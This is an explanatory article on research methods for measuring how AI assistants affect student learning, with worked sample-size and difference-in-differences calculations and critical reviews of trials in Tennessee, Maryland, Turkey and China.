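Randomising whole classes raises the number of students a trial needs. The increase depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. It would be 0 if classes were no more alike than random groups of students, and 1 if everyone in a class had the same score. For classes of m students, researchers multiply the sample size needed when randomising individual students by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With classes of 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the trial needs about 5,340 students per arm, or 214 classes. With classes of 50, it would still need 185 classes per arm, and about 70% more students.

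Giving students a baseline test before the trial starts can reduce the number of students needed. Much of the variation in June scores already exists in September, and researchers can subtract the part that the September scores predict. If those scores predict a share R² of the variation, the required sample falls to (1 − R²) of its former size. A correlation of 0.8 between the two tests gives an R² of 0.64, so the trial needs only 36% as many students, provided that the baseline predicts differences between classes as well as differences within them.

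The last row of this table accounts for partial use. If only half the students use the assistant, an effect of 0.10 SD on users becomes an average of 0.05 SD across all students, and detecting it requires a sample four times as large.

| Design, for an effect of 0.10 SD on users | Students per arm |
|---|---|
| Randomise individual students | 1,570 |
| Randomise classes of 25, with ρ = 0.1 | 5,340 |
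| Also adjust for baseline scores, with R² = 0.64 | 1,920 |
| Also assume that only half the students use the assistant | 7,690 |

In the Tennessee trial, including the earlier MAP score as a baseline cut the standard error of the main estimate from 0.046 SD to 0.019 SD. Without it, Oreopoulos and Low would have needed nearly six times as many year groups to get the same precision. With the year groups they had, they would not have detected their estimated effect of 0.040 SD a term.

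### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

The students in the Tennessee trial were below the expected level in mathematics and attended small-group remedial sessions. Twenty-eight of the 53 year groups used Khanmigo, which gave hints and asked questions but withheld answers.

Across five terms, being in a chosen year group raised students' MAP scores by 1.3 national percentile ranks per term. The effect over a school year, pooling both years, was 0.062 SD, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level. The effect was larger in the second year, as practice time rose, but the difference between the years could easily be chance. The evidence favours a small benefit from the programme but is not conclusive.

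It is much less clear whether the AI tutor contributed to the benefit. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.0072 SD per hour of practice. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo found 0.0047 SD per hour on average, and 0.0086 SD in classrooms that used the time most efficiently. The new estimate falls between those two figures, so practice alone could account for the gain.

Students also made little use of the tutor. In the second year, 96% of them wrote to Khanmigo at least once. But the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the others were short answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk".

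Oreopoulos and Low also compared students within the chosen year groups. Students who mastered more skills on Khan Academy improved more. After controlling for mastered skills, students who chatted more with Khanmigo did not improve more. This evidence is weaker because students chose how much to chat. Also, if a conversation helped a student master a skill, the analysis would count the resulting improvement under the skill, not the conversation.

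### Falling grades at Maryland

The Maryland trial found a much larger effect, and it was harmful. The university had built a study assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o that used each course's materials to answer questions. Provost Jennifer King Rice, who co-wrote the paper, asked for a trial before the university offered the assistant to all 40,000 students. The trial ran in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates.

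Within the same course, students in sections whose instructors had the assistant finished with grades 0.37 SD lower than students in other sections. Their participation on the course website, which includes discussion posts, assignments and quizzes, was 0.90 SD lower. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, a conference version of the paper by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a fall in grades of 0.29 SD across all courses, which is not statistically significant at the 5% level. It estimates that grades fell more than twice as much for students who were the first in their family to attend college as for other students.

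Yet only about 15% of the students offered the assistant ever used it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, adds that about 40% of those users had just one session, and that most use was in one or two science and technology courses. Bartanen, an education professor, would have expected almost no effect from a tool so few students used, and thinks readers could reasonably dismiss the findings for this reason alone.

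The arithmetic supports Bartanen's suspicion. If the assistant affected only the people who used it, an average fall of 0.29 SD means that each user lost 0.29/0.15, or about 1.9 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. Participation fell by about 0.9 SD, so each user would have had to lose about 6 SD, which is hardly possible.

So the offer must have affected students who never opened the assistant, or the two groups differed for some other reason. The offer could have affected these students through their instructors. If instructors set fewer quizzes or discussions because students now had an assistant, participation would fall for the whole class. That would be an effect of introducing the assistant, though not of talking to it. Liu, Sweet and colleagues found that users were more likely than non-users in the same classes to report asking their instructor fewer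 questions. But this cannot explain a change among non-users, and because students chose whether to use the assistant, using it may not have caused the difference.

Chance differences between instructors could also explain the fall of 0.29 SD. The 30 instructors taught about 79 students each. If differences between instructors accounted for a tenth of the variation in grades, the design effect would be 8.8, and the trial would be about as informative as one that randomised 270 students individually. The typical chance gap between the two groups would be about 0.12 SD. But instructors often set their own exams and marking standards, so their share of the variation could well be higher. If it were three tenths, the typical chance gap would be about 0.20 SD, and a fall of 0.29 SD would not be surprising. Adjusting for students' earlier results would reduce these gaps somewhat. Comparing sections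 of the same course removes differences between courses but leaves fewer instructors to compare.

Final grades are a poor measure of learning because they usually combine homework, which students can do with AI, and exams, which they often can't. If an assistant raised homework marks by 10 points and lowered exam marks by 10, a grade that weighted them equally would not change. At Maryland, the estimated effects on homework scores were null or negative, so better homework doesn't seem to have hidden a larger loss. But the grades still don't measure what students could do without AI.

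The trial also didn't test much tutoring. By default the assistant answered questions directly, and at the end of the term only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer instead. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

Rice told a reporter that "we don't have clear findings from the study" (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*), and the university is still holding back the wider release. Rice's assessment seems fair. The result is weak evidence that the assistant made anyone learn less, but it is a reason to run a larger trial with more instructors and a common exam.

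### Comparing two versions of a tutor

The Tennessee and Maryland trials measured access effects. The Turkish experiment by Bastani and colleagues (PNAS, 2025) could also measure a behaviour effect, because two of its three groups had an AI tutor. The tutors covered about 15% of the mathematics curriculum in each of three year groups.

During practice, students with GPT Base, which gave answers, did 48% better than students without AI, and students with GPT Tutor, which gave hints, did 127% better. On a later exam without AI, GPT Base's users scored 17% lower than students who had practised without it. Most of that shortfall is the effect of the assistant's behaviour, measured as the difference in exam scores between the GPT Base and GPT Tutor groups. If Bastani and colleagues had tested only one of the two assistants, they might have concluded that access to AI harms learning (from GPT Base)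 or that it makes little difference (from GPT Tutor).

According to Knowledge at Wharton, the researchers attribute the harm to students relying on GPT Base to solve the problems and not learning the mathematics well enough to manage without it. The experiment covered only part of one year's material, so it does not show whether the harm would grow over a year or whether students would notice their exam results and change how they worked.

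In Tennessee, Khanmigo also withheld answers, and students mostly didn't use it. A tutor that gives only hints may do less harm in each conversation, but students may also use it less, particularly if they can get answers from another chatbot. Researchers could test a hints-only tutor and one that gives answers in the same schools, along with a group that has neither, to find out which leaves students better off after a year. At the sample sizes worked out above, three arms would need about 5,800 students even with good baseline scores and full use.

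### Comparison students with their own AI

Researchers can withhold one assistant from the comparison group, but they can rarely keep those students from using other AI tools. Palmer notes that the Maryland students had access to other AI tools throughout. Suppose 80% of the students offered an assistant use AI for the course, and 50% of the comparison students use an equally good chatbot of their own. Use then differs by only 30 percentage points, so an effect of 0.2 SD on users produces a gap of only 0.06 SD between the groups. Detecting the effect takes about 11 times as many students as it would if everyone in one group used AI and nobody in the other did.

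This problem, known as contamination, usually pulls the estimated effect towards zero. It could explain why a trial found no effect, but it is unlikely to explain a fall as large as Maryland's.

In Tennessee the comparison students averaged less than ten seconds a week on Khan Academy, so few of them can have used Khanmigo at school. Platform records can't show whether they used ChatGPT at home. The design also caused some contamination, because the lottery picked year groups rather than individual students, and a student could move from a year group with Khanmigo into one without it. A quarter of the second year's comparison students had been in a Khanmigo year group the year before. If they kept any benefit, the second-year estimate is too low.

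### Students who leave

A lottery makes two groups alike at the start, but they may not stay alike if different kinds of students drop out of each. Suppose that in both groups at Ines's school, half the students would score 50 in June and half would score 70. Each group would average 60, with an SD of 10. Now suppose that 20 of the 100 weaker students offered the assistant get discouraged and miss the test, while everyone in the comparison group takes it. The remaining 180 average 61.1, so the assistant appears to have raised scores by 0.11 SD, although nobody learned anything from it.

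In Tennessee, students left the remedial sessions when they did well. If Khanmigo helped some students enough to leave, an analysis of only those still in the sessions would omit its successes and underestimate its effect. Oreopoulos and Low therefore used a "once-in, always-in" rule, which kept any student who had started the sessions in the analysis for every later term in which they had test scores. By the final term, 40% of the students in the analysis were no longer in the sessions.

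The researchers also checked what would have happened if they had dropped the students who left the sessions. Among students who stayed, those with Khanmigo had started the term 0.088 SD behind the comparison students, a gap too large to put down to chance. Among all students, the gap was half as large and could have been due to chance. Dropping the students who left barely changed the estimated effect, but the researchers could not have known that in advance.

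Missing test scores were a smaller worry. In both the Khanmigo year groups and the comparison groups, just over 83% of scheduled students had the two scores they needed for a given term. The groups could still have differed in which kinds of students were missing scores, but Oreopoulos and Low found no sign of a difference in the term with the most missing scores, even after accounting for earlier achievement.

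A trial can also lose whole schools. Oreopoulos and Low excluded one Tennessee school because its staff had moved students between year groups in violation of the lottery. When they reconstructed the original assignment and added the school back, the estimated effect per term rose only from 0.040 to 0.043 SD.

### How many such trials exist

Few studies of AI in education can support causal claims, though the number is growing. The blogger L O L G O P (2026) reports in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* that in April 2026 Walker and colleagues counted only 20 such studies among the 800 on AI in schools in their Stanford review. By November their count had risen to 52.

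Counts with looser criteria are higher. In May 2026, the *Impact* listing in Stanford SCALE's research repository had 143 entries tagged as randomised controlled trials. One was about making a humanoid robot more empathetic, and the tag does not mean that anyone has checked a study's quality.

Trials that follow students for a term or more are rarer still. Oreopoulos and Low believe theirs is the largest and longest experiment on an AI tutoring programme in public schools so far, but their estimate was too imprecise to tell whether gains from the first year lasted into the second. Students who had used Khanmigo only in the first year were 0.058 SD ahead of students who had never used it, with a standard error of 0.064.

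## Testing skills after the assistant is taken away

An unassisted test would have been more informative than final grades in the Maryland trial, but these tests are easy to design badly. A single test also can't show whether a student never learned the material or learned it and then forgot it.

### Building the test

Suppose Ines's class spends a month on quadratic equations, and half the students, chosen by lottery, practise with an assistant. To find out how this affects their skills, researchers would need:

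- a baseline test before the month starts, to check that the two groups begin level
- an immediate test at the end of the month, with no AI available
- retention tests after fixed delays, such as one week and four weeks, which the researchers don't announce because students might revise for them
- transfer items, such as a word problem that leads to a quadratic equation when students have practised only bare equations
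- a measure of persistence, such as the share of problems students skip, or how long they spend on a hard problem before giving up

Without transfer items, a test may measure only how well students remember the practice problems. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), adults worked on a task with or without AI, then all answered questions about the same task without AI. Earlier AI use did no detectable harm and modestly improved the answers of less educated participants. The researchers say these gains "carry over" and avoid the word "learning", because nobody had to solve a new problem.

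Asking the same questions twice creates a different problem, since people do better on questions they have seen before. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes a one-week follow-up in three countries. Among American participants, an effect that seemed to last came from claims they had already judged in the first round. Researchers therefore write several forms of a test and make their scores comparable, which is called equating. A simple way is to give half of each group form A first and form B later, and the other half the reverse. Any difference in difficulty between the forms then affects both groups and both dates equally.

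Keeping AI out of the test is also hard. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied programmers recruited online. In their first pilot, 35% of the people they had told not to use AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings only reduced this to about 25%, so they moved to another recruitment platform and checked recordings of participants' screens. The recordings also showed people scrolling between quiz questions and working out answers from code in other questions, so Shen and Tamkin split the quiz across several pages.

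### Never learned or forgotten

Here are invented results for Ines's class, with equal baseline scores and equated forms:

| Average score | Practised with the assistant | Practised without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 80 | 60 | +20 |
| Immediate test, no AI | 50 | 58 | −8 |
| Test four weeks later, no AI | 40 | 52 | −12 |

The assistant's users end up 12 points behind. They were already 8 points behind when practice ended, so they never learned those 8 points' worth of material. Over the next four weeks they lost 10 points while the other students lost 6, which accounts for the remaining 4:

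12 = (58 − 50) + [(50 − 40) − (58 − 52)] = 8 + 4

Students need better practice for material they never learned, but regular review might be enough to prevent the extra forgetting.

Researchers need more students to detect the extra forgetting than to detect the final gap. Suppose each group has 100 students, scores have an SD of 15, and the correlation between the two tests is 0.5. The standard error is then about 2.1 points for both the final gap and the extra forgetting. The 12-point gap is almost six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 4 points of extra forgetting are less than two standard errors and could be due to chance. Detecting the extra forgetting with 80% power would take about 220 students in each group.

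A real experiment with a similar initial gap found almost no extra forgetting among students who had used AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had AI scored 89% on a programming task and those without it scored 69%. On a quiz about the work straight afterwards, the AI group scored 41% and the other group 53%. After 48 hours the scores were 39% and 52%, so the gap had grown only from 12 points to 13. Neither group had forgotten much after two days, which was too short a time to compare how fast they forget.

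In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), Barcaui randomly assigned 120 Brazilian business students to prepare a ten-minute presentation about AI, either with ChatGPT or without any AI tools. About 45 days later, 85 of them took a surprise multiple-choice test. Students who had used ChatGPT averaged 57.5% and the others 68.5%, a gap of 0.68 standard deviations.

The study had no immediate test, so its data can't support Barcaui's conclusion that the ChatGPT users forgot faster. The paper's forgetting curves assume both groups started at 100%, which attributes the whole 11-point gap to forgetting. The students with ChatGPT may have learned less to begin with, especially since they reported studying for 3.2 hours on average, compared with 5.8 hours for the other group.

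Adjusting for study time reduced the gap to 6.5 points, but this result is hard to interpret because ChatGPT probably shortened study time, and students who studied for a long time despite having ChatGPT may have been unusual. The test also measured what each student studied only indirectly, because it covered all the topics, while Barcaui assigned each student just one to present. The trial is decent evidence that students who prepared with ChatGPT knew less six weeks later, but weak evidence about why they knew less.

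Even with two delayed tests, the gap between groups may change because the comparison group's scores change. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses an experiment that compared AI dialogues about a misconception with neutral AI dialogues. The first group's advantage shrank by 15.8 points over two months, and about 62% of that change came from changes in the neutral group's scores. Researchers should therefore report each group's scores over time as well as the gap between them.

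### Giving up after ten minutes

Liu and colleagues ran two trials on fractions in addition to their reading trial, with 1,222 people across the three. In both fraction trials, participants practised on 11 or 12 problems and then tried three alone. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar during practice. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a participant could get one by typing "answer?".

| Trial | People analysed | Solved (AI / no AI) | Skipped (AI / no AI) | Solved, of those attempted (AI / no AI) |
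|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 82% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

The first fraction trial exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but participants with GPT-5 could pass that check without understanding fractions. The exclusions removed about a quarter of the no-AI group and only 3% of the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second trial, they excluded people based on a pretest that everyone took alone, and the gap between the groups fell from 16 points to 6.

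Liu and colleagues scored skipped problems as wrong. The last column leaves those problems out, and the AI groups still do worse by 4 to 11 points. This probably understates the difference in accuracy, since people tend to skip the problems they find hardest.

The evidence on persistence is less consistent. The AI group skipped more in all three trials, but in the second fraction trial, which was the largest, the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants' pay also didn't depend on their answers, so they lost nothing by skipping. Ines might skip a problem in an online study and still attempt every question in an exam that affects her grade.

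The fraction trials provide little evidence about transfer. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had appeared during practice, so people who had worked through it themselves had an advantage on the test. The other two closely resembled practice problems.

Adults are also unlikely to have forgotten how to handle fractions in ten minutes. The no-AI group had just worked through 11 or 12 problems alone and seen the solution whenever they made a mistake, so they were more warmed up than people who had copied answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the AI group gave up more because quick answers may make unaided work feel slow, and because people who haven't struggled with a problem may not find out that they can solve it.

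### Learning a new skill with help

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 experienced Python programmers who had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then worked without AI on a quiz that covered concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

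According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, programmers who had the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The gap is 0.74 SD, but with only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. An earlier pilot with 20 people had found a gap of 1.7 SD, which shows how much small studies can overestimate an effect. Programmers with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

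The gap was largest on questions about finding bugs. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them, which may be how they learned to recognise them. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to break the results down by question type, so this pattern is better treated as a hypothesis. They also gave no later test, and some of what the group without the assistant learned may have faded within a week.

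*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested the same people before, during and after a period with help. The 124 participants solved puzzles in which five clues determined the order of six objects. In the 20-minute middle phase, two groups could click for help from a simulated AI, which always revealed one object's correct position and never explained anything. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each click subtracted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. A third group had no help.

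All three groups improved between the first phase and the last. Participants without help placed 1.95 more objects correctly per minute, those with expensive help 1.66, and those with cheap help 1.32. The pattern suggests that cheap help slows learning, but the evidence is weak because the difference between cheap help and no help passed only a lenient statistical test. The evidence may be weak partly because 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did.

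In the last phase, all three groups were about equally accurate, but people who had cheap help earlier took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for those who had none. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. The extra time could reflect weaker skill or more patience, although these participants at least didn't give up sooner.

Wu and colleagues also found that participants who spent more of the middle phase working before asking for help improved more. An extra minute of independent work was associated with solving later puzzles 2.5% faster and 1.5% more accurately. The number of help requests did not predict improvement. However, participants chose how long to work alone, so the ones who persisted may have been quicker learners anyway.

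### A trial in which AI access helped

The trial by Contractor and Reyes had the opposite result. Students had up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use AI did better on an unassisted test straight afterwards and were still 0.21 SD ahead a week later. The researchers hadn't told students about the second test in advance, and 97% came back for it.

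The gain a week later is not quite statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.068), so it could be due to chance. Essays that students wrote without AI in the same session support it somewhat. Graders who didn't know which students had previously had AI rated the essays of students who had 0.24 SD higher, though this difference is also uncertain.

It is unclear whether the gain faded at all, because the apparent drop may come partly from cheating on the immediate test. Students allowed to use AI were more likely to break the rules on that test, for instance by looking things up. Excluding everyone who admitted this reduces the immediate gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Contractor and Reyes found no rule-breaking on the later test, so it did not inflate the gain of 0.21 SD. The tests also had different questions, five on the first and ten on the second, so forgetting may not explain all of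 the fall in the comparison group's score from 57% to 50%.

This result is consistent with other research. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other experiments that gave learners AI and later tested them without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 SD, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29. Many of those experiments used specially designed tutors rather than ordinary chatbots, so the average is weak evidence of what happens when students use ChatGPT however they like. Some studies find no effect. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes management consultants who did data-science tasks better with GPT-4 but afterwards knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources.

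### Why the results disagree

The kind of task could explain part of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes's students were learning facts and concepts, which a chatbot can explain well. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were learning a practical skill, and an assistant that writes the code takes away their practice. But Barcaui's students did worse with ChatGPT, even though they were also learning concepts and could ask it for explanations.

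Study time seems to matter too. Barcaui let students stop when they liked, and those using ChatGPT stopped much sooner. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same amount of time, and both groups used nearly all of it, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching. At home, Ines might use the time an assistant saves her to watch television, and the benefit could disappear. But time can't explain everything, because Shen and Tamkin's two groups spent similar time on the tasks and still learned different amounts.

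Freedom to use the assistant does not explain the difference in results either, because participants with a chatbot could use it largely as they liked both in the trials that found harm and in the one that found a benefit. But they used it differently. In the second fraction trial, 61% of people with GPT-5 said they had mainly asked for answers. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, 61% of AI users only had it help with their own work, mostly by explaining things, and 9% only had it do the work for them.

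Incentives may have contributed to this. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and gave them a lottery ticket for every correct test answer. Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee and asked them to finish as fast as possible. None of these experiments randomly varied the reward for learning, so the effect of incentives is untested.

More direct evidence suggests that it matters whether people ask for explanations or delegate the work. Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the assistant's users into six patterns of use. The half who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged about 33% on the quiz, while the half who asked conceptual questions or asked it to explain its code averaged about 69%, slightly more than the programmers who had no AI. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, players who often explained their own reasoning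 to the AI later did 0.59 SD better alone than players who had never had it.

These comparisons exaggerate the effect of how people use AI if stronger learners are more likely to ask for explanations. The second fraction trial shows how large this bias can be. Among people with access to GPT-5, 37 said they never used it. They practiced in much the same way as the no-AI group, yet they solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% for the no-AI group. Having an assistant they didn't use can hardly have helped them learn, so most of the 12-point difference probably reflects differences between the people in the two groups. The non-users had not scored significantly higher on the pretest, so a short baseline test may not reveal such differences.

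Experiments that choose at random which learners to steer avoid this bias. Contractor and Reyes found six that gave all their learners the same AI tool but pushed some to use it to support their own work, for example by withholding answers or requiring notes. In four of the six, this raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In one of the other two, written guidance reduced how often students pasted in questions but did not raise their exam scores. Delegating work to the AI is therefore the best-supported explanation for the harm, though discouraging it does not always help.

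### A lost skill or a missing tool

People may do badly just after losing an assistant because the loss itself disrupts them. They have to change their approach, and they may be annoyed or still expect answers within seconds. If Ines had done all her homework with an assistant, she could struggle in the first few minutes of an exam even if she knew the material.

In their second fraction trial and their reading trial, Liu and colleagues tried to account for the shock of losing the assistant. They gave the no-AI group a sidebar with worked examples or reading tips and removed it before the test, which controls for the change in what people saw on the screen. But losing a page of tips is much less of a shock than losing an assistant that will answer every question, so the shock could still explain part of the gap.

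A relearning period would help distinguish the possible causes of a gap in scores. Researchers could give both groups ten unassisted problems with feedback before the main test. If the assistant's users start 8 points behind and catch up after two or three problems, they probably still had the skill but were out of practice at working alone. If they need about as much practice as a beginner, they probably never learned the material. If they need an amount in between, they may have learned it and forgotten it, since people usually relearn faster than they learn. Measuring how quickly they catch up is also useful in practice, because a gap that closes in ten minutes matters little whatever caused it.

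A second test a few days later, with no assistant or practice in between, helps separate the shock of losing the assistant from a gap in knowledge, because the shock should have passed by then and the gap should remain. Taking the immediate test is a form of practice, however, so it can affect scores on the later one. Researchers can avoid this by randomly choosing half of each group to skip the immediate test.

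On this evidence, the shock of losing the assistant cannot explain all of the harm. The programming students were as far behind after 48 hours as they had been right after the task, and Barcaui's students were behind after six weeks. Liu and colleagues' results could still reflect a temporary shock, because they come from a single test minutes after GPT-5 was taken away.

### From minutes to months

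Short experiments can show that a few minutes of delegation leave people less able or less willing to work alone straight afterwards, but not what happens to someone who delegates every week. Multiplying the effect by the number of sessions gives absurd answers. In the second fraction trial, a session of about 15 minutes led to a loss of 0.19 SD. If such losses added up, a student with two sessions a week for 36 weeks would fall almost 14 SD behind. The Turkish students who practised with GPT Base covered far more material than anyone in Liu and colleagues' trials, but ended up only about 0.2 SD behind.

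The effect could still grow over time. If getting quick answers makes unaided work feel harder, Ines may ask the assistant sooner next time and get even less practice. Mathematics also builds on itself, so a student who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra. But a bad mark in November might persuade her to change how she studies, or her teacher might notice and intervene. Hour-long experiments don't capture any of these effects.

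These studies also mostly measure whether people acquire a new skill, not whether they keep an old one. Shen and Tamkin's programmers had never used Trio, so they had no skill with it to lose. To study skill loss, researchers would have to start with people who already have the skill, let some of them use an assistant for months, and test everyone without it at intervals. Frequent testing might preserve the skill, so it would be better to test a different random subset of each group each time.

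Some evidence covers longer periods but lacks random assignment. *Verification Learning Theory* mentions a month-long study in which people's unaided accuracy at judging fake news fell, but the study had no comparison group. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses records from a mathematics platform that cover almost three years after ChatGPT's release.

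## Using school records when nobody was randomly assigned

Schools and learning platforms already keep years of results, so researchers can study long-term AI use without waiting years for a trial. But the students in these records chose whether to use an assistant, so simply comparing users' marks with non-users' marks would be misleading.

### Comparing changes instead of scores

Suppose Ines's school didn't assign students at random. Some students started using an assistant in January, others never used one, and everyone took supervised exams in December and June.

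| Average exam score | December | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started using an assistant in January | 64 | 62 | −2 |
| Never used one | 60 | 65 | +5 |

In June the assistant's users are 3 points behind. In December, before they had it, they were 4 points ahead, so they have lost 7 points relative to the other students. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one group's change from the other's:

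(62 − 64) − (65 − 60) = −7

Comparing how much each group's scores changed cancels out any fixed difference between the groups, such as richer parents, and anything that moves both groups' scores equally, such as an easier exam in June.

The answer is right only if both groups' averages would have changed by the same amount without the assistant, though the groups can start at different levels. This is the parallel-trends assumption. Here it means that the users' average would also have risen by 5 points, from 64 to 69. If the users were losing interest in school and would have gained only 1 point, the assistant's real effect is −3.

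Researchers can't test this assumption directly, so they usually check whether the two groups' marks changed by similar amounts in the months before students started using the assistant. If the gap was already changing in the autumn, the assumption is probably wrong. A steady gap supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, since whatever led students to try the assistant in January may also have changed their marks from then on.

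### When students start at different times

Real students don't all start in the same month. Staggered difference-in-differences therefore groups them by starting month and makes a separate comparison for each group. For students who started in month *g*, the effect in month *t* is:

ATT(*g*, *t*) = (their average change from month *g* − 1 to month *t*) − (the average change of never-users over the same months)

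ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated", the average effect on the students who started. Researchers can then average across groups to estimate, for example, the effect six months after starting. The parallel trends assumption now has to hold for every group.

A simpler method puts all students and months into one regression, but this can compare late starters with students who started earlier. Suppose an assistant lowers every user's score by 3 points a month. Ines starts in April and Tom started in January. Both scores fall 3 points in April, so comparing Ines with Tom makes it look as if the assistant had no effect on her. In 2021, the economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published a method that avoids this by never using students who have already started as the comparison.

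### 26,811 students in one Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) applied that method to 30 months of results from nine secondary schools in central China. The 26,811 students took monthly closed-book exams in every subject and did weekly homework on a platform that recorded when they opened and submitted each assignment.

The school records didn't show who used AI. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked students in a survey when they had first used it, and teachers told them to look up the registration dates in their apps. Reported use rose from almost nothing in 2022 to about 80% by the time of the survey, and students mostly reported using Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

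Strömberg and colleagues express scores as a percentage of the average among students not yet using AI.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of starting to use AI |
|---|---|
| Homework scores, 6–10 months after starting | +18% |
| Time per homework assignment, 6–10 months after starting | 19 minutes less (from 64 to about 45) |
| Monthly exam scores, 6–10 months after starting | −20% |
| College entrance exam, at least two years after starting | −18% |
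| High-school entrance exam, at least two years after starting | −24% |

Before students started using AI, their monthly exam scores were within about 0.2% of the scores of students who never used it, and followed the same trend. After they started, their scores fell for about six months and then levelled off. Scores fell by 5% among students who reported using AI for less than an hour a week and by 30% among those who reported five hours or more.

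Most users seem to have had AI do their homework. After more than five months of use, 81% of them finished assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than the quickest students without AI. These faster users got high marks on homework but very low marks in exams. Users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time. But the researchers sorted students by how they behaved after starting to use AI, so this doesn't prove that making the faster users spend longer would restore their scores.

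### Losses that took two years to build up

Monthly exams mostly test recent lessons, while the entrance exams cover several years. A student who started using AI five months before an entrance exam had learned most of the material without it, so the average loss across all AI users was only 7% on each entrance exam in June 2025. The losses of 18% and 24% apply to students who had started at least two years earlier.

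*The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026) reports the 24% as a fall in overall student performance, which is much too high. About 78% of the students who took the entrance exams used AI, so a 7% loss among users lowers the average for all students by about 5.5%.

Researchers should choose a study length that suits the span of material in the final test. A one-term trial that used an entrance exam as its outcome would miss most of the loss, while a trial of about six months that used monthly exams could detect nearly all of it.

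Strömberg and colleagues conclude that short studies systematically underestimate how much AI harms learning in the long run. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence on monthly exams because they did not track any student's entrance-exam loss over time. Instead, they compared students who took the entrance exams in the same month but had started using AI at different times. The early starters tended to have higher marks before they used AI, and high-scoring students had larger losses.

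The losses are also larger than the explanation about older material can account for. Among students in the entrance-exam years, the corresponding losses on monthly exams were 21% for ninth-graders and 14% for twelfth-graders. If three years of lessons counted equally and AI harmed only what students learned after they started using it, the expected losses after two years of use would be about 14% and 9%. The reported losses were 24% and 18%. Later lessons may depend on earlier ones, so that losses compound, or the early starters may have differed in some other way.

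With only one or two entrance-exam results per student, the researchers could not check whether the groups' scores had been moving in parallel. They used each student's last monthly exam before starting AI as the "before" score, although it was a different kind of exam from the entrance exam. A separate regression that adjusted for earlier results gave similar average losses of 5% to 6%. Reassuringly, the twelfth-graders who later used AI had scored almost the same as the never-users on the 2022 high-school entrance exam.

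### An effect of 1.4 standard deviations

The 20% fall in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 standard deviations (SD), enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 8th. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls this drop extraordinarily large for education research and compares it with a gain of 0.31 SD in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria.

Strömberg and colleagues explain that the figure looks so large partly because they averaged each student's scores over seven to nine subjects. Someone who is good at physics and poor at history ends up near the middle, so averages vary less between students than scores in one subject do, and the same fall is a larger number of SDs. In mathematics alone, the loss was 22%, or 0.84 SD.

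This explanation is correct, but it raises a question about the data. If *k* subjects have equal SDs and any two have a correlation of *r*, then:

SD of the average = SD of one subject × √((1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*)

In these records, averaging across subjects halves the SD. With eight subjects, that requires a correlation between subjects of about 0.14, which is surprisingly low because students who do well in one subject usually do well in others. With a correlation of 0.6, averaging would reduce the SD by only a fifth.

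The choice of SD also makes the effect look smaller than it would by the usual method, which uses the SD among untreated students. Strömberg and colleagues used the SD across all students and months, which falling scores among AI users had increased. In September 2022, the SD among students who never took up AI was 9.8 points (for the year groups with records going back that far), so a 20-point fall is about 2 SD by that measure.

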